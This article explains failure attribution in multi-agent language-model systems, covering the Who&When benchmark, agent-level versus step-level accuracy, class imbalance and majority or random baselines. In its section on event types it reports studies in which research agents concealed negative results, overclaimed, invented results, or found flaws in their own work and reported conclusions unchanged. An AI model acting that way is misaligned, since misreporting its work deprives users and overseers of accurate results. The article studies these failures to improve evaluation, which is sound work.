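# Class imbalance and majority-guess baselines in agent-level accuracy for failure attribution

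## What does agent-level accuracy measure?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, such as running a search or writing code, receives the result, and then chooses the next action. A multi-agent system uses several agents on one task, usually with different roles and tools. When the system returns a wrong answer, its developers have a step-by-step record of the run, called the trace, which can be more than a hundred steps long. They want to find where the run went wrong so they know which prompt, tool or model to fix.

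Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed traces in which a failure attribution method names the same agent as the benchmark's label. Failure attribution is the task of naming the agent, and often the step, that caused a failed run. Developers have mostly done this by reading logs, which is slow and takes expertise. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed using language models instead and released Who&When, a benchmark on which much of the later work reports its scores, including agent-level accuracy.

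### One failed run

One run in Who&When used Magentic-One, a general-purpose system of five agents from Microsoft Research. The task was to find the cheapest way to mail a DVD from Hartford, Connecticut, to Colombia by FedEx, DHL or the US Postal Service.

In *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), an Orchestrator directs a team of agents. It first writes a list of facts, guesses and planned steps. Before each move, it answers five questions: is the task finished, is the team going in circles, is the team making progress, which agent goes next, and with what instruction? If the team stalls too often, the Orchestrator rewrites the plan.

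The Orchestrator cannot touch a web page itself. WebSurfer does that. It turns each instruction into a single browser action, such as a click, a search or a scroll, and reports back with a screenshot and a description. Fourney and colleagues compare the arrangement to technical support by telephone, where the person who knows what to do has to talk someone else through it. FileSurfer does for documents what WebSurfer does for web pages, through a read-only viewer. The Coder writes programs and analyses what the other agents have collected. ComputerTerminal runs the programs, and needs no language model to do so. (The Who&When logs list an "Assistant" where one would expect the Coder, apparently the same agent under another name.)

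*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed log of the DVD run. The Orchestrator first sent WebSurfer to look up FedEx rates, and WebSurfer ran a Bing search that produced no price. The Orchestrator then asked for DHL rates, but at step 8 WebSurfer clicked a link to the FedEx rate calculator instead and returned an empty form. At step 9 the Orchestrator wrongly noted in its ledger that it had the FedEx information. The team spent the next sixty-odd steps partly filling in forms, and stalled and replanned more than once. The run ended at step 73 without a price from any carrier, when WebSurfer again typed the name of the postal service's price calculator into Bing.

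WebSurfer clicked the wrong link, but the Orchestrator recorded a result that did not exist, and every later turn built on that record. Either agent could arguably be blamed, but the benchmark attributes the failure to WebSurfer at step 8, on the grounds that WebSurfer "did not return the useful information needed to answer the question."

### The formal definition

Zhang and colleagues define the task for turn-based systems, in which exactly one agent acts at each step. Let $\varphi(t)$ be the agent that acts at step $t$, $a_t$ its action, and $s_t$ the state of the system at that point. A run is then a sequence

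$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T),$$

and $Z(\tau)$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds.

The definition rests on an imagined intervention. Take a failed run, choose a step $t$ at which agent $i$ made a mistake, replace that one action with a correct one, and let the run continue from there. Write $\tau^{(i,t)}$ for the run that results. The mistake was a decisive error if the replacement turns failure into success:

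$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1 \ \text{ if } Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A single run can contain several decisive errors, since there may be more than one point at which a correction would have rescued it. Zhang and colleagues settle this by taking the earliest. If $C(\tau)$ is the set of all pairs $(i,t)$ with $\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1$, the label is

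$$(i^*, t^*) = \underset{(i,t)\,\in\, C(\tau)}{\arg\min}\ t.$$

Here $i^*$ is the responsible agent and $t^*$ is the decisive step. The project page of *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* gives the same definition in plain words: "the earliest mistake whose correction would change failure into success."

Labels cannot follow this definition exactly. Suppose that WebSurfer had opened the right page at step 8 and returned a DHL price. The question also required prices from FedEx and the postal service, so step 8 is decisive only if the team would then have found those too, and nobody can tell that from the log. Language models' outputs also vary between runs, so the same correction might make one rerun succeed but not another, whereas $\Delta$ allows only a yes or a no. The annotators had to use their judgement, and their instructions also differed slightly from the formula. The guidelines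 had them begin by picking the agent that made the most serious mistake, which is often, but not necessarily, the agent with the earliest decisive error.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns blame differently. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, labels the step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent makes an error that another agent is supposed to catch, the run can still recover until the second agent fails to catch it, so the second agent gets the blame. Under this rule, the DVD run might well count against the Orchestrator, at step 9 or later, because the Orchestrator is responsible for tracking progress. A method that answered "WebSurfer" for the same run would then be wrong instead of right, and the count of failures per agent would change too.

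### How Who&When came about

The benchmark contains 184 failed traces: 126 from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for every query, and 58 from Magentic-One, whose team never changes. The two subsets are usually called "algorithm-generated" and "hand-crafted", respectively. Zhang and colleagues count 127 systems, which fits 126 CaptainAgent teams plus Magentic-One (own arithmetic). The questions come from GAIA, which has multi-step problems for general-purpose assistants, and AssistantBench, which has time-consuming tasks on the live web. GAIA accounts for 98 of the CaptainAgent traces and 30 of the Magentic-One traces, and AssistantBench accounts for 28 in each subset.

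*Adaptive In-conversation Team Building for Language Model Agents* (Song, Liu et al., 2024) describes CaptainAgent, in which a lead agent decides what roles a subtask needs, fills each role with an existing or newly generated agent, and gives the agents their profiles and tools. The team discusses the subtask, another model summarises the conversation, and the lead agent decides what to do next, with the same team or a new one. Agents are named for their roles. For example, one Who&When trace, about a video in a blog post on programming tools, includes a VSCode_Expert and a VideoContentAnalysis_Expert. By contrast, WebSurfer is the same agent in all 58 Magentic-One traces, so a developer can ask how often it is at fault.

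The traces also differ greatly in length. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report that a CaptainAgent trace averages 8.7 turns and never exceeds 10, while a Magentic-One trace averages 51.6 and can reach 130. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 29 steps for the hand-crafted subset, so the two groups presumably count different things. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also report 5.7 distinct agents per Magentic-One trace, which is more than the system has. The most likely reason is that the logs record the Orchestrator's private notes and its instructions to other agents under separate names.

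Three experts produced the labels in three rounds. They first split the traces among themselves and named a responsible agent and a decisive step for each, flagging the cases they were unsure about. They then discussed the flagged cases until they agreed. Finally, they checked one another's work to make sure everyone was applying the same standard.

Experts can agree on a label that the trace does not support. Who&When records each agent's output but omits much of its input, including its prompt and the part of the conversation it could see. Chen and colleagues reviewed all 184 cases and concluded that in at least 21% of them, or about 39 traces (own arithmetic), a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from such a log. A method that gets one of these cases right has either inferred something the log does not contain or guessed correctly.

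Fuller records help, but people still disagree. TraceElephant includes the inputs, and Chen and colleagues measured how well its annotators agreed before any discussion. They used Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, so people, too, find the step harder to identify.

### Two scores, one much easier than the other

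Take $N$ failed traces. For trace $n$, let the label be $(i^*_n, t^*_n)$ and let a method's answer be $(\hat{\imath}_n, \hat{t}_n)$. Writing $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false,

$$\text{agent-level accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{\imath}_n = i^*_n],$$

$$\text{step-level accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{t}_n = t^*_n].$$

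Neither formula gives partial credit. An answer one step away from the decisive step counts the same as an answer sixty steps away.

Some methods predict only a step and take the agent from it, so that $\hat{\imath} = \varphi(\hat{t})$. If the step is correct, the agent is too, so these methods' agent-level accuracy can never be lower than their step-level accuracy. A language model acting as judge usually names an agent and a step separately, so it could in principle find the right step and name the wrong agent. Methods far more often get the agent right and the step wrong, because an agent acts many times in a run and choosing any of its steps gives the correct agent.

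The DVD run has a real instance of this. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method works in two stages, first scoring each step on its own for signs of error and then passing some of the later steps' scores back to the earlier steps they depended on. The first stage alone picked step 73, WebSurfer's last futile search. That is 65 steps too late, and a developer who went to look would find a symptom, with no hint of the wrong link at step 8. For step-level accuracy the answer is simply wrong. For agent-level accuracy it is a full success, since WebSurfer acted at step 73 too. WebSurfer acted at least a dozen times in that run, and every one of those turns would have earned the same credit. (The second stage moved the answer to step 8.)

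Agent-level accuracy can be much higher than step-level accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues prompted a small Qwen model to attribute failures in Magentic-One traces, it named the right agent 46% of the time but never the right step. They call agent accuracy "strictly coarser" and point out that the two scores need not move together, so a gain in one is weak evidence of a gain in the other.

A developer who knows that the browsing agent is at fault knows whose prompt and tools to check first, even without knowing the step, and in a team of five that rules out a lot. But a correct agent-level answer doesn't show that the method understood the run. A judge that names the right agent but the wrong step may have roughly understood the run without being able to place the error, or it may have understood nothing and just blame the browsing agent in most runs.

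### Blaming the usual suspect

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues say the agent score is lenient because a trace has few agents. Even a random pick will be right fairly often, and a guesser can do better by picking the agent that is usually at fault.

The base rate of a label is the share of all failures that carry it. Class imbalance means some labels are much more common than others. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label, which equals that label's base rate.

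Suppose that a benchmark contains 100 failed runs of one five-agent team, and that its labels blame the browsing agent in 55 of them. A program that always blames the browsing agent, without reading the traces, has an agent-level accuracy of 55%. Now suppose that a language model reads all 100 traces and also scores 55%. It could have got this score by diagnosing some difficult failures that the program would miss and getting as many easy ones wrong, or by blaming the browsing agent every time and giving a different-sounding reason in each case.

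Real benchmarks have agents that could be at fault in most failures. In Magentic-One, the obvious candidate is WebSurfer, because so many of the questions require it to use the live web, where pages are confusing and forms do not work. Real scores also fall in this range. The best method in Zhang and colleagues' original experiments named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. How much of a 55% score could a method get without reading the trace?

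## How unevenly are failures spread over agents and event types?

Magentic-One has five agents, so an even spread would give each of them 20% of the failures. When Zhang and colleagues charted the labels of Who&When's 58 hand-crafted traces, only four agents appeared, and WebSurfer was blamed most often.

The tally behind that chart seems to be unpublished, but anyone with the data can reproduce it by counting the values of the "mistake_agent" field in the released traces. Without that count, we know only a lower bound on WebSurfer's share. To lead three other agents over 58 traces, it must account for at least 16 of them, or 28% (own arithmetic).

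TraceElephant, by Chen and colleagues, gives a better idea of the size of the lead. It has 220 failed traces: 91 from Magentic-One, 85 from CaptainAgent and 44 from SWE-Agent, which fixes bugs in code. SWE-Agent is a single agent, and the labels blame its parts, such as the planning or the editing component. Agents that act on the outside world, by browsing, collecting information online or editing code, cause roughly half of the failures or more. Orchestrators and planners cause 18–29%. Chen and colleagues also charted Who&When's labels and found that they closely match TraceElephant's, so WebSurfer probably accounts for around half of the hand-crafted failures.

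CaptainAgent is harder to describe this way because its agents' names change from trace to trace. Chen and colleagues can pool its web-browsing experts into one type and find that it fails a lot, but agent-level accuracy requires the exact name. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues count an average of 3.6 agents per CaptainAgent trace, so someone who knows that web experts usually fail still has to work out which of three or four names is the web expert's.

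Chen and colleagues describe CaptainAgent's failures as "dispersed" over the course of the run, not over agents. In Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, the decisive steps cluster near the start, which they link to the orchestrator's first plans and routing decisions. This seems slightly at odds with the orchestrator's share of failures, which is at most 29%. A possible explanation is that the first searches also happen early, and a vague instruction from the Orchestrator may become visible only when WebSurfer runs a bad search.

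### The browser or the orchestrator?

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*. They built four systems in which a GPT-4o orchestrator directed a team of executor agents, and ran them on benchmarks including GAIA and AssistantBench. They sorted the failures by hand into orchestrator failures (errors in planning or routing) and executor failures (errors in using tools). Orchestrators caused 67.7% of the failures on average. Their share was highest, at 79.0%, in a system that answers questions from retrieved news and a knowledge graph. It was lowest, at 63.8% (own arithmetic, from the executors' 36.2%), in a web-browsing system.

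One of the four systems, Agent Coder, follows Magentic-One's design, with an orchestrator directing a WebSurfer, a FileSurfer, a Coder and a terminal. Its orchestrator caused about 64% of its failures, if 67.7% is a plain average over the four systems (own arithmetic). Agent Coder and the other system not yet mentioned would then average 64.0%, and neither can be below 63.8%. In TraceElephant, which includes Magentic-One itself, no orchestrator or planner caused more than 29% of failures.

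The two teams' different groupings of agents cannot explain this. Zhu and colleagues group all executors together, which should make the executors' share larger. Grouping TraceElephant's agents the same way would give all agents except the orchestrator a combined share of at least 71% (own arithmetic), about twice what Zhu and colleagues found.

TraceElephant's rule about recoverable errors doesn't help either. It shifts blame towards orchestrators, so TraceElephant should show more orchestrator failures than Who&When, but the two have much the same distribution. This comparison uses two charts of different runs, so it could miss a shift of several points. Still, it suggests that choosing between these two rules changes fewer labels than one might expect from the DVD run.

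The way Zhu and colleagues sorted failures is a more likely explanation. They describe the annotation in a single sentence and give no rule for runs in which both the orchestrator and an executor made mistakes, which seem to have been common. In some of their traces, the orchestrator noticed that an executor had returned something wrong and rearranged the work, but then lost track of the task and either looped or stopped too early. An annotator who looks for the first error will blame the executor, while one who looks at how the run ended will blame the orchestrator. Zhu and colleagues accept that this partly explains the orchestrator's larger share. The DVD run, with its sixty-odd steps of stalling and replanning, could easily count as an orchestrator failure in their scheme.

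The tasks differ as well. Zhu and colleagues' benchmarks include HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and a team that writes code from a short description gives its WebSurfer few chances to make mistakes. Labelling and task differences probably each account for part of the gap, but separating their effects would require annotators to label the same set of runs under both schemes.

### When the rule picks the culprit

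In some studies, the labelling rule almost entirely determines how failures are distributed. *WebSight* (2025) describes a web agent with separate components for planning, reasoning, acting and verifying. Based on a manual check of each component's output, the paper attributes seven failures to reasoning, five to planning and three to action, which puts reasoning at 47% (own arithmetic). It also notes that every wrong answer is a failure of the verification component, which should have caught the error, but it leaves that component out of the count. If verification were included, its base rate would be 100%, and a program that always blamed the verifier would always be correct.

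*AgentWebBench* (2026) assigns blame with a rule that a program can apply. A user agent looks for information by contacting content agents, each of which hosts its own documents. On search and recommendation tasks, a failure counts against the user agent if it never contacts a content agent that has a correct document. Otherwise it counts against the content agents, even when the user agent contacts the right source and then mishandles the results. Two people applying this rule will always agree, whereas annotators reading logs may not. Under the same rule, which side fails more often depends on the model and the task. On web search, for example, Qwen models fail more often on the user agent's side.

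A rule may also have to supply a label when a run has no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. They replayed every failed run to check whether any action had made the goal unreachable, meaning that the correct actions could no longer reach the required state. They found such an action in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In the other 530 (own arithmetic), the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach. Naagarajan and Streif label these runs at the point where the agent gave up, either the hand-off to a human or the last step that used a tool. They acknowledge that this is a convention, and it puts most of their labels near the end of the run.

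### Event types

Failures can also be labeled by event type, meaning what went wrong, instead of by agent. The published figures for event types look even more uneven than those for agents, but several of them can't be compared with the base rate of a benchmark that allows only one answer per failure.

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models on 40 tasks involving everyday applications such as calendars, email and notes. Of the runs that did not pass, 95.4% had tool failures, 75.0% had an invalid format, 69.7% had trouble reconciling conflicting sources, and 59.2% had verification failures. Three other types each occurred in 44–53% of these runs. The percentages add up to about 4.5 types per failed run, so tool failure makes up only 21% of all labels (own arithmetic).

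The 95.4% is also less informative than it looks. Liang and colleagues judge success by the final state of the applications, for example whether the event is in the calendar and the reminder is set. They define tool failure as a missing, incomplete or misdirected write to one of those applications. A run that leaves the calendar in the wrong state will usually meet that definition, so the label adds little to the fact that the run failed.

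In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out research projects from the first idea to the written report. Eight combinations of a model and the software around it each attempted 100 tasks, and a judge agent checked all 800 runs, not only the failed ones, for 45 failure patterns. In the most common pattern, which appeared in 660 runs (82.5%), an agent found a critical flaw while reviewing its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. But the judge found 12,712 instances of failure patterns in total, about 16 per run, so this pattern accounts for only 5.2% of them (own arithmetic).

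Fei and colleagues then group the 45 patterns under four root causes. Problems of scientific integrity, such as shortcuts and concealed negative results, account for 33.5% of the instances. Claims that don't match the evidence account for 31.0%, shallow thinking and failure to change course for 27.6%, and engineering faults for 7.9%. The largest label therefore covers 5% of the instances when they are divided by pattern and 34% when they are divided by root cause. The most common pattern, ignoring a flaw one has found, is in the group for shallow thinking and failure to change course, not the largest group. Engineering faults are rare partly because only 7 of the 45 patterns describe them.

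*What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2026) gives each failed run exactly one label, so each class's share of failures is a true base rate. The study ran 40 models, nearly all small and open-weight, as agents inside a database program, and a server checked each run's result. The 2,100 failures fall into four classes. In "clock" failures, the agent ran out of time or turns; in "capability" failures, it never used a tool; and in "verification" failures, it filed a report that the server rejected. "Transport" covers the remaining runs, in which the agent used tools and had time left but never delivered a result.

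Some runs ran out of time without using a tool, so they fit the definitions of both clock and capability failures. If the program checks the clock definition first, capability is the smallest class, with 363 failures (17.3%). If it checks the capability definition first, capability has 510 failures (24.3%) and is the second largest class, while clock drops from 25.8% to 18.8%. Bozoğlan and colleagues put the overlap at 231 runs, although only 147 change class in their table (510 minus 363). They prefer to check clock first because nearly all of the overlapping runs also produced no text, which looks more like a model that never started than one that chose not to act. Transport is the largest class in either order, at 36.2%.

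Bozoğlan and colleagues also left planning runs, in which the agent has no tools, out of the failure count. A planning run can only fail by running out of time or by not using a tool, so including these runs would have inflated the clock and capability classes without adding any failures to the transport class.

Bozoğlan and colleagues also compare their result with ToolFailBench, where failing to call a tool is by far the larger problem. Part of the difference comes from how each classifies a complete tool call that the model writes as ordinary text, so that the program never executes it. ToolFailBench counts this as a missing call, while Bozoğlan and colleagues count it as a transport failure because they think the program should have recognised it.

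The table shows how much the size of the top label depends on whether one counts runs or labels.

| Study | Most common label | Share of runs with it | Share of all labels (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Liang and colleagues | Tool failure | 95.4% of failed runs | 21% |
| Fei and colleagues | Flaw found but not fixed | 82.5% of all runs | 5.2% |
| Bozoğlan and colleagues | Transport | 36.2% of failed runs | 36.2% |

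These three papers describe how agents fail but do not score methods for attributing failures. Fei and colleagues come closest, by checking their own judge against human experts on 50 runs. The judge's agreement with the experts on individual patterns was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The papers' figures are therefore evidence that failures are spread unevenly over event types, but they do not show whether any attribution method beats always guessing the most common label.

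### Why some agents get most of the blame

An agent that takes more turns has more chances to make a mistake. Let $n_a$ be the number of turns that agent $a$ takes in a typical run, and $p_a$ the chance that any one of them contains an error that sinks the run. If such errors are rare, the agent's share of the failures is roughly

$$\text{share}_a \approx \frac{n_a\,p_a}{\sum_b n_b\,p_b}.$$

In Magentic-One, the Orchestrator chooses the next agent before every move, so it acts about as often as all the other agents combined. If every turn were equally likely to cause a failure, the Orchestrator would cause the most failures. WebSurfer causes more, so its turns must be riskier. If WebSurfer causes about half the failures and the Orchestrator at most 29%, a WebSurfer turn is at least 1.7 times as likely to cause a failure as an Orchestrator turn (own arithmetic).

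One explanation is that WebSurfer has to handle the live web, while the Orchestrator mostly handles text from other agents in its team. Chen and colleagues explain the failures of agents that work with websites, APIs and files in much the same way. Zhu and colleagues attribute most failures to orchestrators, but the executors' share was highest in their web-browsing system, because of broken image URLs and unexpected page content. Their orchestrators did worst where they had to reconcile conflicting reports from several retrieval agents. In both studies, failures tend to be attributed to whichever agent has the hardest task.

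The tool-call figures in *STAGE-Claw* also suggest that failures can depend more on how hard an action is than on how often agents attempt it. The agents made 79.8% of their calls to command-line tools and only 6.7% to tools for messaging and changing application state, yet the most common failure was a bad or missing write to applications such as the calendar. Counting calls would miss some of these failures, such as when an agent never tries to set a reminder it should have set.

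The choice of tasks therefore determines much of the skew. AssistantBench's live-web tasks supply 48% of Who&When's hand-crafted traces (own arithmetic). A set of spreadsheet questions would presumably shift blame from WebSurfer to FileSurfer and the Coder. Naagarajan and Streif found that actions that made the goal unreachable accounted for about 2% of failures in retail customer service but nearly 40% in airline customer service. In benchmarks with planted errors, the builders' method can also shape the distribution. Xu and Gao (2026) make this point in *Auditing Failure Attribution* about one system whose final step is at fault in 52.1% of traces.

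Blaming the earliest error assigns more failures to agents that act early. In an invented example, a planner acts once, at the start, with a 30% chance of a mistake that makes the run fail. A worker then takes ten turns, each with a 5% chance of such a mistake. About 58% of runs fail. Labelling the first fatal mistake in each failed run makes the planner the most common label, with 52% of failures, while labelling the last assigns 69% of the same failures to the worker.

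It can also be hard to tell which mistake caused a run to fail. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares first-mistake labels from several language models with estimates of the run's chance of success after each step. Depending on the model, 65–87% of the labels fell after the real cause or on a step that did not lower the chance of success. GPT-6 judges tended to pick steps too early, when something looked wrong but had done no damage yet, while GPT-5.5 and o3 tended to pick steps too late, when the task was already lost. If early steps belong mostly to planners and late ones to workers, the agent blamed most often in a benchmark could depend on which model labeled it.

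The agents have changed since many of these traces were made. In the failures that Zhu and colleagues sorted, for example, the orchestrator ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the executors ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-4. A newer model might handle most of the web pages that WebSurfer failed on, so planning would cause a larger share of failures. It might equally plan better and still get stuck on forms. In Fei and colleagues' tests of more recent models, overclaiming was among the ten most common patterns for all eight combinations, but invented results appeared in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max.

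## How do you compute the score of a guess that reads nothing?

If we know how often each agent is at fault, we can calculate what a guess would score. Let $p_k$ be the share of failures whose label names agent $k$, and let $q_k$ be the share of traces for which a method answers "agent $k$". Suppose that the answers are independent of the labels, so that the method names an agent just as often when that agent is innocent as when it is responsible. The chance that the label and the answer both name agent $k$ is then $p_k q_k$, and the expected accuracy is

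$$E[\text{accuracy}] = \sum_k p_k q_k \;\le\; \max_k p_k .$$

The sum is a weighted average of the label shares, so it cannot exceed the largest share. Unless several agents tie for the most failures, the only way to reach that maximum is to always name the one with the most.

Take an invented benchmark of 100 failures, with labels that blame WebSurfer for 60, the Orchestrator for 25, the Coder for 10 and FileSurfer for 5. A program that picks one of the four agents at random scores 25%, and would do so however uneven the labels were. A program that copies the label frequencies, naming WebSurfer 60% of the time, the Orchestrator 25% of the time and so on, scores

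$$0.60^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.05^2 = 43.5\%.$$

A program that always names WebSurfer scores 60%. A program that names agents at random, each as often as it appears in the labels, scores lower on average, because whenever it names an agent other than WebSurfer, its chance of being right is 25% or less instead of 60%.

You can use the same sum to assess a judge that does read the traces. Suppose a judge blames WebSurfer in 80 of these invented failures, the Orchestrator in 15 and the Coder in 5, and gets 58 right. If its answers had nothing to do with the labels, it would get about 52 right ($0.80 \times 0.60 + 0.15 \times 0.25 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 52.25\%$). Unless the difference is luck, its answers probably contain some information about which agent was at fault. But a developer could get 60 right without the judge by blaming WebSurfer every time.

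The limit of $\max_k p_k$ applies only to guesses that treat all traces alike. A content-blind rule can also use which agents took part, how often each one acted and in what order. Write $x$ for whatever the rule uses. The best it can do is name the most common agent for each value of $x$, which gives

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_k P(k \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_k p_k .$$

In the invented benchmark, suppose that WebSurfer never acted in 20 of the 100 runs, and that the Orchestrator was to blame in 12 of those 20. A program that blames WebSurfer if it acted and the Orchestrator otherwise gets 72 runs right, 12 points above the majority baseline, without reading any trace text. Lift therefore compares a method with the best content-blind rule, which may not be the majority baseline.

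### Rules to try

Most of these rules take a few lines of code. For trace $n$, let $k_n$ be the number of agents that act, $T_n$ the number of turns, $m_n(a)$ the number of turns that agent $a$ takes, and $i^*_n$ the responsible agent, as before. Each rule's accuracy is its average credit over all traces. The last column applies the rules to an invented trace of ten turns, in which the Orchestrator takes five turns, WebSurfer four and the Coder one. The Orchestrator acts first, WebSurfer acts last, and WebSurfer is labeled as the responsible agent.

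| Rule | Credit for trace $n$ | Invented trace |
|---|---|---:|
| Any agent in the trace, with equal odds | $1/k_n$ | 33% |
| The agent of a random step | $m_n(i^*_n)/T_n$ | 40% |
| The most active agent | 1 if $i^*_n$ takes the most turns | 0 |
| The first speaker | 1 if $i^*_n = \varphi_n(0)$ | 0 |
| The last speaker | 1 if $i^*_n = \varphi_n(T_n-1)$ | 1 |
| The most common agent $c$, or a fallback $d$ if $c$ is absent | 1 if $i^*_n = c$, or if $c$ is absent and $i^*_n = d$ | 1 |

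The weakest guess worth reporting picks an agent uniformly at random. Its expected accuracy is $E[1/k]$, the average of $1/k_n$ over all traces, where $k_n$ is the number of agents in trace $n$. If half the traces in a benchmark have two agents and half have ten, the guess is right 50% of the time in the small teams and 10% of the time in the large ones, so it scores 30%. Dividing 1 by the average team size of six gives only about 17%. This shortcut never overestimates the score, so it can serve as a lower bound when only the average team size is known.

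Published averages are therefore enough to compute lower bounds. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues count 2.7 distinct agents per trace in TraceElephant's CaptainAgent subset and 2.1 in its Magentic-One subset, so an equal-odds guess scores at least 37% on the first and 48% on the second (own arithmetic). A method that named the right agent in half of TraceElephant's Magentic-One traces would barely beat that guess. In Who&When, Magentic-One has 5.7 names per trace, so the bound is only 17.5% (own arithmetic).

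Guessing the agent of a randomly chosen step favours agents that act often. This is more accurate than picking each agent with equal probability if responsible agents take more than an equal share of the turns on average, which is likely when each extra turn gives an agent another chance to cause the failure.

In Magentic-One, the Orchestrator speaks first and usually takes the most turns, so blaming the first speaker and blaming the most active agent both amount to blaming the Orchestrator. That would score at most about 29% if the labels were distributed like TraceElephant's. Picking the most active agent other than the Orchestrator would usually select WebSurfer on web tasks, and should do much better. This rule still ignores content, since it uses only names and turn counts.

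Positions between the first and last turns are also worth trying. In Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' statistics for Who&When, the decisive step comes on average at the fourth of 8.7 turns in CaptainAgent traces and after about 15 of 52 turns in Magentic-One traces. Naming whoever acts at a fixed point in the first third of the run could therefore do better than naming the first or last speaker. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report three simple rules, which pick the longest step, the shortest or a random one, but they score only the step, not the agent.

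### Teams whose names change

"Always blame WebSurfer" works as a rule for Magentic-One, but CaptainAgent has no equivalent because its agents' names change from trace to trace. A rule based on memorised names would have to fall back on a default guess for most CaptainAgent traces.

Turn-based rules avoid the problem, since every trace has a first speaker and a most active agent. The alternative is to group the names into roles, for example web research, programming and checking, and to blame whichever role fails most often. If $r_n$ agents in trace $n$ have that role, the rule has to choose among them at random and earns a credit of $1/r_n$ when one of them is responsible. In an invented benchmark where web experts cause half the failures, and half of those failures come from teams with two web experts, the rule scores

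$$0.5 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5) = 37.5\%.$$

Whoever groups the agents should use only their names and finish before looking at the labels. Otherwise, they could easily put an ambiguous agent, such as a "data verification expert" that also searches the web, into whichever group raises the rule's score. A language model could do the grouping, and the rule would remain content-blind as long as the model is given only the names.

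For the equal-odds guess, team sizes are enough. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, tested a protocol in which the agents of a failed team vote on who was to blame. They used 121 of Who&When's 126 CaptainAgent traces and report how many agents each has: two agents in 23 traces, three in 89 and four in 9. The equal-odds guess therefore scores (own arithmetic)

$$\frac{1}{121}\left(\frac{23}{2} + \frac{89}{3} + \frac{9}{4}\right) = 35.9\%.$$

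Those teams have 2.9 agents on average (my calculation), whereas Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues count 3.6 in nearly the same traces, which would put the lower bound at 27.8%. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues need agents that can vote, so they may have left out participants without a language model, such as a terminal that only runs code. If annotators never blame such a participant, leaving it out of the draw raises the score by several points, even though the guess still reads nothing. Researchers who report a baseline should therefore state which candidates it draws from.

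### Do the published random baselines hold up?

Zhang and colleagues reported different figures for random guessing in their original experiments on Who&When, 29.10% on the CaptainAgent traces and 12.00% on the Magentic-One traces. Later papers repeat these figures.

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, present a method that reruns a failed task 20 times and looks for recurring actions. Their random baseline "randomly selects an agent or action from the logs", and they report the same 29.10% and 12.00%. Their combined figure of 23.71% is the average of the two, weighted by the number of traces (own arithmetic). Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, present a method that maps how the steps of a run depend on one another. They also report 29.10% and 12.00%, and call the random guess a "lower-bound baseline". Neither paper includes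 a rule that always blames the most common agent, although Ge and colleagues compare their method with 12 others and Wang and colleagues with eight.

The 29.10% could well come from picking uniformly at random among all the names in the log, since it lies just above the lower bound of 27.8% that follows from 3.6 agents per trace. It is about seven points below the 35.9% expected from picking the same way from Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' shorter lists.

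The 12.00% cannot come from picking uniformly at random among the agents in the logs. With an average of 5.7 names per trace, a random pick has an expected score of at least 17.5%. An expected score of 12% would require an average of more than eight agents per trace (own arithmetic), but Magentic-One has only five. Picking among only those five would raise the expected score to at least 20%.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the 12.00% figure. A single random draw on 58 traces could easily come out five points too low, but the closest possible score is seven correct answers, or 12.07% (own arithmetic). The figure is more likely to be an average over many draws or a calculated expectation. It also doesn't seem to come from picking a random step and naming its agent. That method would score 12% only if the responsible agent took 12% of the turns on average, but WebSurfer and the Orchestrator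 take most of the turns and get most of the blame.

Another possible explanation is that the Orchestrator appears in the logs under several names. Its private notes are tagged "(thought)", and its instructions have an arrow pointing to the recipient. If the label is just "Orchestrator", a program that picks one of the logged names at random and requires an exact match will always be wrong when the Orchestrator is responsible. If the Orchestrator is responsible for 29% of failures, the top of the range in TraceElephant, the expected score would be about $0.71 \times 17.5\% = 12.5\%$ (own arithmetic), close to the published figure. Confirming this conjecture would take the original calculation, but Zhang and colleagues' instructions for running their code list three methods, all of which prompt a language model, and no random baseline.

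Their figures for picking a step at random don't match a recomputation either. They report 19.06% on the CaptainAgent traces, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues get 12.10%.

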